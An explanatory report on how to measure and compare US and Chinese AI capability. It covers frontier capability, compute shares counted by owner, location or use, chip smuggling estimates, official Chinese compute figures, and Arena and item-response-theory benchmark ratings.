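# Measuring National AI Capability: Which Metrics Can Compare the United States and China

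## What a measure of national AI capability has to measure

National AI capability is a loose term for how much a country can do with artificial intelligence. Estimates of it influence export controls, defense budgets and news coverage of an AI race, nearly always between the United States and China. It has no standard unit, so analysts count what they can get data on, such as chips, test scores, patents or dollars, and each count produces its own ranking.

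Measures published in 2026 give very different impressions of how the United States and China compare in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March. In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put the strongest Chinese model it had tested about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. The Chinese government put the country's usage at 140 trillion tokens a day in March, as Zhu reported for the news service Yicai in *China’s Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*. If all four measured the same thing, the first three would show a near tie, a modest American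 lead and an overwhelming one, and the fourth would have no obvious scale.

All four can be correct, because they concern different things. Seeing why takes a little vocabulary.

An AI model is a program whose behavior comes from billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and adjusting the weights until its predictions improve. Anyone who has the weights can then run the model, which means giving it a request and getting an answer. This is called inference. Both training and inference use compute, the processing power of specialized chips. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) treats training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as a cost that continues with every request. In practice, companies keep spending on training because they train the next model while they sell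 the current one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for running models.

Models read and write in tokens, small pieces of text that are often only part of a word, and providers bill by the million tokens. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score and compare models. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download it and run it on their own chips. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that many of the top Chinese models are open-weight and most of the top American ones are not. This makes use harder to measure, because running a downloaded model on one's own chips doesn't show up in the developer's billing records.

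### Frontier capability, capacity and diffusion

Suppose country A has the best model in the world and 1,000 chips to run it on, while country B has an older model and 10,000 chips. Which country has more AI capability?

Suppose both countries attempt the same hard mathematical proof, and A's model succeeds on one attempt in five while B's succeeds on one in a thousand. A proof is much easier to check than to find, so each country can try repeatedly and keep any proof that works. If A has time for 10 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. B has ten times the chips, so it makes 100 attempts, and its chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or a bit under 10%. The extra chips would let B match A with a model that succeeded only 2.2% of the time, about a ninth of A's rate, but they don't help if B's older model can't do the proof at all.

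Now suppose both have a million customer calls to answer in a day, and one chip handles 100 calls a day with either model. A has enough chips to answer 100,000 calls, while B has enough to answer them all. Even if A's model resolves 95% of the calls it answers and B's only 85%, A resolves 95,000 calls and B resolves 850,000.

So A leads in frontier capability, what a country's best model can do, and B leads in capacity, how much AI work a country can run at once. The example doesn't show whether companies in either country have connected a model to their phone lines. That is a matter of diffusion, how widely people, firms and the state use AI, and a country can lead in diffusion without leading in either of the other two. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranked the United Arab Emirates first, with 70.1% of working-age people using generative AI in the first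 quarter of 2026, and the United States 21st, with 31.3%. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) had already noted that the countries leading in AI use got there without frontier models or large data centers of their own.

Microsoft divides the subject in nearly the same way. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) introduced three separate indices, and Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gave the results for the two countries:

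| Meaning | Microsoft's index | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | AI Frontier Index | at the frontier | 5.3 months behind |
| Capacity | AI Infrastructure Index | 53.7 GW of data centers | 31.9 GW of data centers |
| Diffusion | AI Diffusion Index | 26.3% of working-age people | 15.4% of working-age people |

The capacity row is the weakest, since it covers data centers of every kind, including the ones that store email and stream video.

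Which meaning deserves the most weight depends on what one thinks AI is for, and the two governments seem to disagree about that. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an American bet that the best model will bring lasting strategic advantage and a Chinese bet that adoption at scale will matter more. Chan similarly testified that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and human-level general AI, but that Chinese policymakers are mostly pursuing efficiency, adoption and robots. Someone who expects the best model to help build an even better one will look at the most advanced models, while someone who thinks AI is more like electricity will look at how many factories use it.

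### Whose AI is it?

Country A can make up for its shortage by renting chips abroad. An analyst then has to decide which country those chips count toward. The analyst could defensibly go by where the chips are located, who owns them, or who runs work on them.

Economists have long handled this problem by keeping two totals. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what people and machines produce inside a country's borders, whoever owns the machines. Gross national product (GNP) counts what the country's own residents and companies earn, wherever they earn it. Production at a Toyota plant in Kentucky adds to American GDP, while the profit that goes to Toyota in Japan adds to Japanese GNP. The two totals are close for most large economies, but Ireland's GDP is far above its GNP because foreign multinationals book huge profits there. People can therefore disagree about how rich the Irish are simply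 because they use different totals.

A country's AI compute, like Ireland's economic output, can differ substantially depending on whether it is counted by location or ownership. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on Nvidia chips that it rents from an American cloud provider in a Malaysian data center. That compute is Malaysian by location, American by ownership, and Chinese by use. Similar arrangements are common enough that Chan lists overseas compute among the reasons Chinese labs have stayed close behind American labs.

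Epoch AI's fourteen-to-one ratio counts compute by who owns it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that compute rented by a lab counts for the cloud company, and that the location of the chips is outside the project's scope. The Chinese total therefore excludes everything Chinese companies rent offshore. It also excludes smuggled chips, which are in China and serve Chinese users but don't appear as Chinese in the sales records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is the rated speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.) The median would be roughly a third of all the compute in China.

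Counting compute by owner distorts the American total much less than China's. OpenAI used an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but owned very little of that hardware, so it would appear very small in a ranking of owners. However, the companies it rents from are also American. Counting by use instead moves compute from Microsoft to OpenAI and leaves the US total about the same, but it can change China's total.

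Each rule suits a different concern. Location matters most in a crisis, because a government can seize or disconnect chips in its own territory. Ownership determines who receives the rental income and who chooses the customers. Use comes closest to capability, since renting chips doesn't make the model trained on them any worse, though the renter can lose access.

A measure also needs a rule for models made in one country and used in another. According to Chan, Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, the open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. That use belongs in a count of how widely Americans use AI and in a count of how far Chinese models have spread, so an analyst who adds the two counts together counts it twice.

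### Price, quantity and quality

Revenue misses most of what the Chinese strategy of giving model weights away is supposed to achieve. Chris Miller, who wrote the semiconductor history *Chip War*, argues in an interview with Ostrovsky (2026), in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*, that revenue is the best metric of deployment because people pay for what they find useful. But revenue is price multiplied by quantity, so free weights bring in none, however many people use them. Chan reports that American companies are far ahead in direct revenue, while Chinese models are ahead in downloads on the sharing site Hugging Face.

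Even when everyone pays, price and quantity are hard to separate if the product keeps improving. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 personal computers in one year for $1,500 each, and ten years later sells another 1,000 at the same price, but the newer machines do fifty times as many calculations per second. A statistician who counts computers will find that neither price nor quantity has changed. One who counts calculations will find that quantity has risen fiftyfold and the price of a calculation has fallen by 98%. Both methods give revenue of $1.5 million in each year, so sales figures can't show which is right. Probably neither is, because the right answer depends on what buyers do with the machines. A computer that is fifty times faster doesn't type a letter fifty times faster, though it may do a week's engineering simulation in an afternoon. Economists call correcting for such improvements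 quality adjustment.

Token counts have the same problem. Say users in country A spend $100 on 10 million tokens at $10 per million, while users in B spend $100 on 100 million tokens at $1 per million. If A's model finishes a typical job in a tenth of the tokens B's model needs, the two countries got the same amount of work done. If A's model can finish jobs, like the proof, that B's can't finish with any number of tokens, then for those jobs one country's tokens can't be converted into the other's at any rate.

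### Four tests for any measure

A measure first has to use the same unit in both ecosystems, an ecosystem being a country's AI developers, chips, cloud providers and users taken together. User counts can fail this test badly. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts China's rate of use at 16.3% in the second half of 2025. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) counted 602 million users in December 2025, or 42.8%, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. CNNIC divides by the whole population and Microsoft by people aged 15 to 64, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. China has a little under a billion people in Microsoft's age range, so 16.3% of them is about 160 million users, and CNNIC's figure is nearly four times that.

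Microsoft estimates AI use from telemetry on its own products, scaled for device market share, internet access and population. If most Chinese users reach AI through domestic phone apps, Microsoft observes little of that use directly, and its estimate for China depends almost entirely on the scaling. CNNIC may also define a user more loosely. Microsoft calls its series the strongest cross-country measure available. That may well be true for comparing France with Spain, but the series is shaky for comparing China with the United States. The ranking of the two depends on which Chinese figure is used, because the US figure of 28.3% for the same half-year is well above Microsoft's figure for China and well below CNNIC's. CNNIC's count has since passed 700 million, according to *Libro azul de Wuzhen* (2026).

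The next question is whether the measure concerns frontier capability, capacity or diffusion. Most bad arguments about the race confuse these. Stanford HAI concluded that the gap in model performance had "effectively closed", but that finding concerns the frontier as one leaderboard records it and is compatible with a huge gap in chips. People make the opposite mistake when they treat a country's chip stock as a measure of its best lab's strength. An Epoch AI researcher's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Much of the rest serves cloud customers, advertising systems and other products.

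A third test is whether a country can raise the number without getting any stronger. Token counts do poorly on this test. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports that China's daily total went from 140 trillion in March to over 500 trillion in June, and it's hard to believe that Chinese AI more than tripled in strength in that time. An industry analyst quoted in the Wuzhen article pointed out that making a short drama with AI can take far more tokens than drafting an article. Test scores have a similar weakness. On the benchmarks that the Chinese developer DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the best American models. CAISI, which fixed its own list in advance and included tests that aren't public, put the gap at eight months.

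The last test is whether a measure moves before or after capability does. Chip sales come early because the seller books the revenue on delivery, and Epoch AI notes that installing the hardware can take weeks or months more, before any training starts. Electricity comes earlier still, and JPMorganChase argues that changes in China's grid will shape the frontier years before they show up in a benchmark. Benchmark scores arrive with the finished model, and revenue and user numbers come later. Early signals are more useful to forecasters but less closely tied to capability, because so much can happen between the chips and the model. In January 2025, hardware alone gave good reason to expect a wide American lead, but DeepSeek then released R1, which came much closer to the American models than many people relying on hardware had thought possible.

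## Shares of the world's AI chips

Epoch AI has published three estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power: just over 5%, about 10% and 15%. Most of the difference comes from what each estimate counts, and a few additions reproduce much of it. Someone could still quote the 5% to argue that American export controls are working, or the 15% to argue that they aren't. All three estimates start from the rated speed of chips, which analysts usually convert into H100-equivalents.

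### From chips to H100-equivalents

An AI chip mostly multiplies and adds. Its rated speed is the number of these operations it could do each second if it never had to wait for data. The numbers it works on can take up 16, 8 or 4 bits of memory. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise, but on most AI chips halving the bits roughly doubles the rated speed. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, is rated at about 2 quadrillion operations a second (2 PFLOPS) with 8-bit numbers and about half that with 16-bit numbers.

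Analysts convert chips to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the 8-bit speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main Chinese AI chip of 2025, at 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations a second, a little over three-quarters of the H100's. The roughly 600,000 910Cs that Huawei made that year therefore come to about 460,000 H100-equivalents.

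The inputs to these calculations are uncertain. Huawei's published ratings for the 910C don't include an 8-bit speed, so You and colleagues doubled the 16-bit one. The number of chips is even less certain. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 653,000 910Cs and the brokerage Bernstein estimated 350,000, while the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 for all of Huawei's AI chips combined. The Commerce figure may cover only chips made entirely inside China, which would exclude the many Huawei chips that contained foreign parts.

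Mixing up precisions is a cruder error, and an easy one to make. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) rates a machine that Huawei plans to build at 524 EFLOPS in 8-bit precision and 1,000 EFLOPS in 4-bit precision. The 8-bit rating works out to about 265,000 H100-equivalents. Mistaking the 4-bit rating for a 16-bit one would give about a million.

Comparisons between Huawei and Nvidia depend heavily on whether chip counts are converted to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's roughly 5.9 million. Huawei's total includes about 430,000 910Cs, equivalent to roughly 340,000 H100s. The other 1.07 million are the newer Ascend 950, which has half the H100's 8-bit speed, so they add roughly 540,000 H100-equivalents, for a total of 880,000. Nvidia's chips average nearly four H100-equivalents each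 and total 23 million. After conversion, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and it reaches only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty.

This is a quality adjustment, the same correction as counting calculations instead of computers. It uses just one characteristic, though. A slightly fuller version would value one chip relative to another at

(ratio of speeds)ᵃ × (ratio of memory bandwidths)¹⁻ᵃ

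where memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can fetch data from its memory, and *a* is the weight on speed. The H100-equivalent sets *a* to 1, which treats bandwidth as worthless.

The Ascend 950DT, the better-equipped version of Huawei's Ascend 950, runs at 2 PFLOPS at 4 bits and has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. Nvidia's B300 runs at 13.5 PFLOPS and has a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second. The Huawei chip is worth 0.15 of the Nvidia chip with *a* at 1, which counts only speed, and 0.5 with *a* at 0, which counts only bandwidth. Halfway between, it is worth 0.27. Economists would normally infer buyers' weights from prices. Epoch AI's rough prices are $20,000 for the Huawei chip and $40,000 for the Nvidia chip, a ratio of 0.5, which would fit buyers who cared only about bandwidth. This is weak evidence, because Epoch AI assumed the Huawei price and Chinese firms can't freely buy the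 B300 instead.

A chip answers a request in two stages. It first reads the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer, which takes less arithmetic but more memory bandwidth, because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's weights from memory. Huawei makes a version of the Ascend 950 for each stage. Both have the same processor, so both count as half an H100, although the reading version has a memory bandwidth of only 1.6 terabytes a second.

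Nvidia's H20 is hard to rate in H100-equivalents. Nvidia designed it to comply with the 2023 American export rules, with about 15% of an H100's speed but high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes it as arguably better than the H100 for running models. Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100-equivalents. If each one counted as a full H100, China's total would increase by almost 1.3 million, and its estimated share would rise from 5% to about 11%. This calculation is lopsided because it re-rates only one chip. Still, the choice of unit can matter as much as any question about smuggling.

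Rated speed also leaves out the connections between chips. A large model runs on many chips at once, and a chip is idle while it waits for another's results. Huawei does comparatively well on these connections. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910C chips in one fast network, while the comparable Nvidia rack links 72 chips. SemiAnalysis puts the Huawei system at 300 PFLOPS at 16 bits, almost twice the Nvidia rack's speed.

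Huawei's Ascend chips probably deliver less of their rated speed than Nvidia's chips do, because the software tools for them are less developed. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's own mature tools, whereas Epoch AI describes the Chinese equivalents as unstable and badly documented. A Hugging Face survey of model documentation found only one notable lab, Zhipu, that disclosed training on Ascend chips. The survey may have missed others, because the documentation for at least 40% of top models did not indicate the hardware used.

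Epoch AI has begun to build a better unit, the Inference Performance Index. Introduced in November 2026, it accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks step by step) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. But nearly every published figure for national shares still uses rated speed.

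### Rebuilding the three shares

The 5% estimate is based on who owns the chips. It covers chips that mainland Chinese companies bought legally from Nvidia and AMD, plus Huawei's chips, up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI put the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so China's share is roughly 1.1 million.

The biggest omission inside China is smuggled hardware. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated it in two ways. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents disappeared from legal supply chains. Epoch AI reduced that figure to allow for allegations that may be wrong, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% is detected. The second multiplies the number of gray-market sellers in China by how much a typical seller sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000,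 and a combined median of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is well inside that range, but it isn't independent support, because both projects draw on the same earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The estimates can also change a lot with new evidence. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of a single case, in which American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting chips.

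The world total already includes smuggled chips, because they were sold before they were smuggled, so accounting for them only moves them from another country's total to China's. Adding chips from China's smaller manufacturers raises both China's total and the world's, because Epoch AI tracks only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. ChinaTalk's figures for nine of the companies Epoch AI leaves out, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, add up to about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

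What remains is computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. ChinaTalk's median is about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million, and it treats this as the least certain part of its count. Adding everything up gives a rough ladder for the end of 2025:

| Added at each step | H100-equivalents | China's running total | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
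| Legal purchases and Huawei's chips | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | 5.5% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Other Chinese chipmakers | 0.2 million | 2.0 million | 10% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 million | 3.0 million | 15% |

Adding smuggled chips and chips from the smaller chipmakers raises the 5% estimate to 10%, matching the other estimate. The match is less exact than it appears in the table, because the third row would be 8% at the low end of the smuggling range and 14% at the high end.

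Epoch AI reached its own 10% differently, from customs records and Chinese production since 2022. This method counts hardware by where it ended up, regardless of who bought it, so it can include some smuggled chips though it isn't designed to detect them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in known smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy around 200,000 H100-equivalents, a little under a third of the median estimate.

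The dates also differ, because Epoch AI published the customs estimate in October 2026 and the ladder stops at the end of 2025. Huawei's small output in 2026 should have lowered China's share since then. So if the customs total extends well into 2026, more hardware has reached China than the ladder implies.

The 15% estimate is older and cruder. Epoch AI based it on a May 2025 list of known clusters, which are large groups of chips that work together. By the same list, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance. Part of the gap between 10% and 15% is timing, because China's share was falling. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, which suggests it was 10 or 11 million H100-equivalents at the end of May. If smuggling and Huawei's production both ran evenly through the year, China had about 1.3 million inside its borders by then, or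 12% of the world's stock.

Incomplete coverage could easily account for the last three percentage points. According to the website *US vs China*, the list covers 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance. If China's true share were 12%, the list would show 15% if it covered Chinese clusters about 1.3 times as completely as everyone else's. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, treated the Chinese entries as a lower bound because so many systems are missing. They are a lower bound on the quantity of Chinese compute but not on China's share, since the list also misses most American chips.

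The ladder's last row is also 15%, but this is a coincidence. One figure covers chips in China that appear on a partial list, and the other includes a million chips' worth of hardware in other countries.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* calculated a fourth share from the same ownership data by converting Epoch AI's figures to gigawatts of power. It put China at about 11%, double its share by speed, because Chinese-owned chips need more electricity for the same rated performance. Huawei's data center in Horinger, for instance, has about 2.1 kilowatts of power per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.1 for the data centers OpenAI rents. Measuring in gigawatts doesn't adjust for chip quality, so a country with less efficient chips gets a larger share for the same computing capacity.

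### The Chinese government's count

Chinese officials publish the country's AI computing power and its world rank, but not its share of the world total. They call the measure intelligent computing power, meaning the rated speed of AI hardware, and state it in EFLOPS at 16 bits. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026) reports that the National Data Administration put it at 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1,590 EFLOPS, at the end of 2025 and ranked China second in the world. An H100 does about 1 PFLOPS at 16 bits, so one EFLOPS is roughly 1,000 H100s.

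| Date | Official count (EFLOPS, 16-bit) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | 9.8 million |

The other entries come from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, as reported in Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) and TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

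The December count lies between the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI could trace to legal purchases and Huawei, and the 2.0 million in the third row of the ladder. It would be 8% of the chips sold worldwide by then, and 10% of the roughly 16 million that *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates were actually running. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a projection by the market research firm IDC of 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, about a third less than the government later reported.

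The official series also grew faster in late 2025 than the known supply of chips can easily explain. It rose by about 800 EFLOPS between June and December, or 800,000 H100-equivalents. Half a year of Huawei's 2025 output plus half a year of smuggling comes to around 500,000, and the smaller Chinese chipmakers might add about 70,000. Legal Nvidia sales had mostly stopped in April. Perhaps chips that companies had bought earlier came online late, or perhaps the data administration counts more widely than the ministry. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the ministry announced only in September 2026 that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, so the earlier totals may have depended on what local governments and companies chose to report.

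A local figure allows a rough check. According to an article published by the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026) in June, the city of Hohhot has over 125,000 PFLOPS of computing capacity, 96% of it for AI. If that is measured at 16 bits, the AI portion is about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images that Huawei's data center in Horinger, which is part of Hohhot, had only 19,000 until May 2026. Other companies have data centers in the city and may well account for the difference. But the article doesn't state the precision, and at 8 bits the city's total would be only half as large.

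The count includes all existing hardware, however little it is used. Xinhua gives a utilization rate of 71.4%, but that figure covers computing facilities of every kind, not just those for AI. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by a state research institute, found that use of AI facilities varied widely and singled out those built by local governments as falling short. The ministry's national target of 9,800 EFLOPS also gives local officials a reason to build or report capacity that nobody needs.

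### Chips in Malaysia

The largest unknown in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American cloud company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. If the cluster has 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the world's stock, and Oracle owns the chips and rents them all to ByteDance, Epoch AI would assign that 1% to the United States in its ownership data and to Malaysia in its customs data, while a count by use would assign it to China.

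The fourteen-to-one ratio falls a lot if the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are counted as China's, assuming they all belong to the five big American owners. Also counting smuggled chips and chips from the smaller Chinese makers brings it down to a little over four to one.

Whether chips rented abroad are as useful as domestic ones is disputed. ChinaTalk argues that long-distance delays probably stop Chinese firms from using them for large training runs. That isn't very convincing, because a training run needs its chips close to each other, not to the company's headquarters. A reader made the same objection under the article and suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle, which seems more likely. Those limits would restrict some training and some services for Chinese users, but a lab could still use chips in Johor to train on public text.

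Chips can also move between countries without the sales records showing it. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, as possibly smuggled. No court has established that they went to China.

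Counting chips by location may become a worse measure of what Chinese firms can use. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. The more closely they comply, the more of their best compute will be in countries like Malaysia and so left out of China's share.

### What a compute share can show

A country's share of the world's AI compute is close to a direct measure of its total AI capacity. After adjusting for differences in memory and software, a country that can use three times as many H100-equivalents can answer about three times as many requests with the same model. The share is less informative about any one project, because a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, and a country's chips may be scattered among hundreds of owners.

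Huawei's Horinger site gives some idea of the scale of Chinese data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks its construction in satellite images and uses signs such as blurred cooling fans to judge whether a building is running. It put the site at 41,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 and 81,000 in August, with 141,000 expected in early 2028. The August figure is 7% of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest. Epoch AI scales down Horinger's capacity because only about 76% of the racks in the surrounding development zone are occupied.

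Frontier capability is harder to infer from a country's share of AI chips, because much compute goes to other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five American labs with the most compute together probably used less than half.

China's total is also large compared with the needs of a single lab. The median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about what xAI had, and the 3 million that Chinese companies could use at home and abroad exceed OpenAI's 1.7 million. No Chinese lab has access to anything near all 3 million, but if the best-supplied one had a tenth, it would have 300,000, about what OpenAI had in late 2024. So a lab in a country with a small share of the world's compute might be little more than a year behind OpenAI in hardware, and its progress would then depend on how well its researchers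 used the chips.

In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI had too few chips to serve its new model, Kimi K3, which beat leading American models on some tests. Within days of releasing it, the company suspended new subscriptions. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, quotes the company as saying that demand had come close to the limits of its capacity. Existing subscribers kept their access, though many users found K3 noticeably slower than its American rivals. These problems are roughly what one would expect from a small share of compute.

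But one company's shortage is weak evidence about a whole country. AsiaOne's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia who agreed that Moonshot lacked the chips for the surge but thought the main reason was probably that it hadn't foreseen K3's popularity. K3 is also unusually demanding to run, with 2.8 trillion parameters. American labs run short as well. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause.

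Labs differed in how much spare hardware they could find. That spring Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. In July, Horinger had about 41,000. Moonshot had another option, however, because it planned to publish K3's weights by July 27. After that, any company with enough chips could run the model for customers. This included American cloud companies, whose capacity counts toward the United States in all of these shares.

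## Benchmark scores and the scales built from them

Kimi K3 beat leading American models on some tests and lost to them on others, as new models usually do. Developers can choose from dozens of benchmarks and no model comes first on all of them, so stating how far ahead one country's best model is requires combining many results into one number. The two usual methods both produce ratings that look like chess ratings. Stanford HAI found a near tie using ratings based on human votes, while CAISI found an eight-month lag using ratings based on test questions.

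### Ratings from votes

Arena, formerly LMArena, is a website where people type in a request and see answers from two models without knowing which is which. They vote for the answer they prefer, and the site turns the votes into ratings on a scale borrowed from chess. On that scale, the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side wins:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A and B are the two models' ratings. Models with equal ratings each win half the votes, and a model 400 points ahead wins ten votes for every one it loses, or 91%.

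In March 2026 the top American model on Arena, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI reported the 39-point difference as a lead of 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464. Dividing by the American rating would give 2.6%. The choice of denominator probably also explains why Stanford HAI's report gives the lead of closed models over open-weight ones as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, since the 49-point gap is 3.3% of 1,503 and 3.4% of 1,454.

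The bigger problem is that the scale has no natural zero. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating without changing any predicted vote. The American lead would then be 1.6%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead, the lead would be 8.4%. Celsius and Fahrenheit have the same problem. In Celsius, 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees, a difference of only 36%.

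The 39-point gap means that Claude would win about 56% of votes against Dola-Seed, leaving out ties. That is a small lead, and it used to be much larger. According to Fortune (2026), the best American model had over 1,300 points in May 2023 and the best Chinese one had under 1,000. With that gap, the Chinese model would have won at most 15% of the votes, compared with 44% in 2026. Stanford HAI was therefore right that the gap on Arena had mostly closed, though the percentage it used is a poor way to express the gap.

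The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) misreported a percentage difference in Arena ratings as a lead of "less than three percentage points" and compared it with a 2023 gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks. The two gaps can't be compared, because a percentage point on a benchmark is one question in a hundred and an Arena rating doesn't measure the share of questions answered correctly.

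*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates of 9% in May and 6% in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October, "the lowest on record". These figures and Stanford HAI's can't all be on the same basis, because neither 6% nor 3% could be a record low on a scale that had already reached 2.7%, and Stanford HAI's own series had been as low as 0.4% in February 2025. Treating all these estimates as one series would suggest that the American lead tripled between March and May and then shrank by two-thirds.

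Arena has weaknesses even when people interpret its ratings correctly. Voters may prefer an answer for its length or style, although Stanford HAI used ratings adjusted for style. Stanford HAI also cites Singh and colleagues, who argue that developers can test several variants of a model before one appears publicly, and that training on Arena-type conversations improves a model's results on tests derived from Arena.

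A more basic limit is that many requests are easy. If both models write a good wedding toast, the voter picks almost at random, which brings the models' ratings closer together even if one is much better at advanced mathematics. This probably explains much of why the Arena gap is so small.

### Ratings from test questions

Tests with right answers don't need voters, but models are rarely all scored on the same tests. In DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the table comparing V4 Pro with its rivals has blanks, partly because two Chinese competitors' services were too busy to respond. Averaging only the available scores would favor a model that has no scores on the hard tests.

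Item response theory (IRT), a method from school testing, gets around this by estimating the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. CAISI uses its simplest version:

p = σ(θ − δ)

In this formula, p is the probability that a particular model solves a particular question, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and δ (delta) is the question's difficulty. The symbol σ (sigma) stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if its ability is 1 higher than the difficulty and 12% if it is 2 lower.

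The data form a grid with a row for each model, a column for each question, and a mark for each success or failure. A computer then estimates the model abilities and question difficulties that make those results most likely. Solving questions that most other models fail raises a model's estimated ability, so a strong model can get a high rating from hard tests alone.

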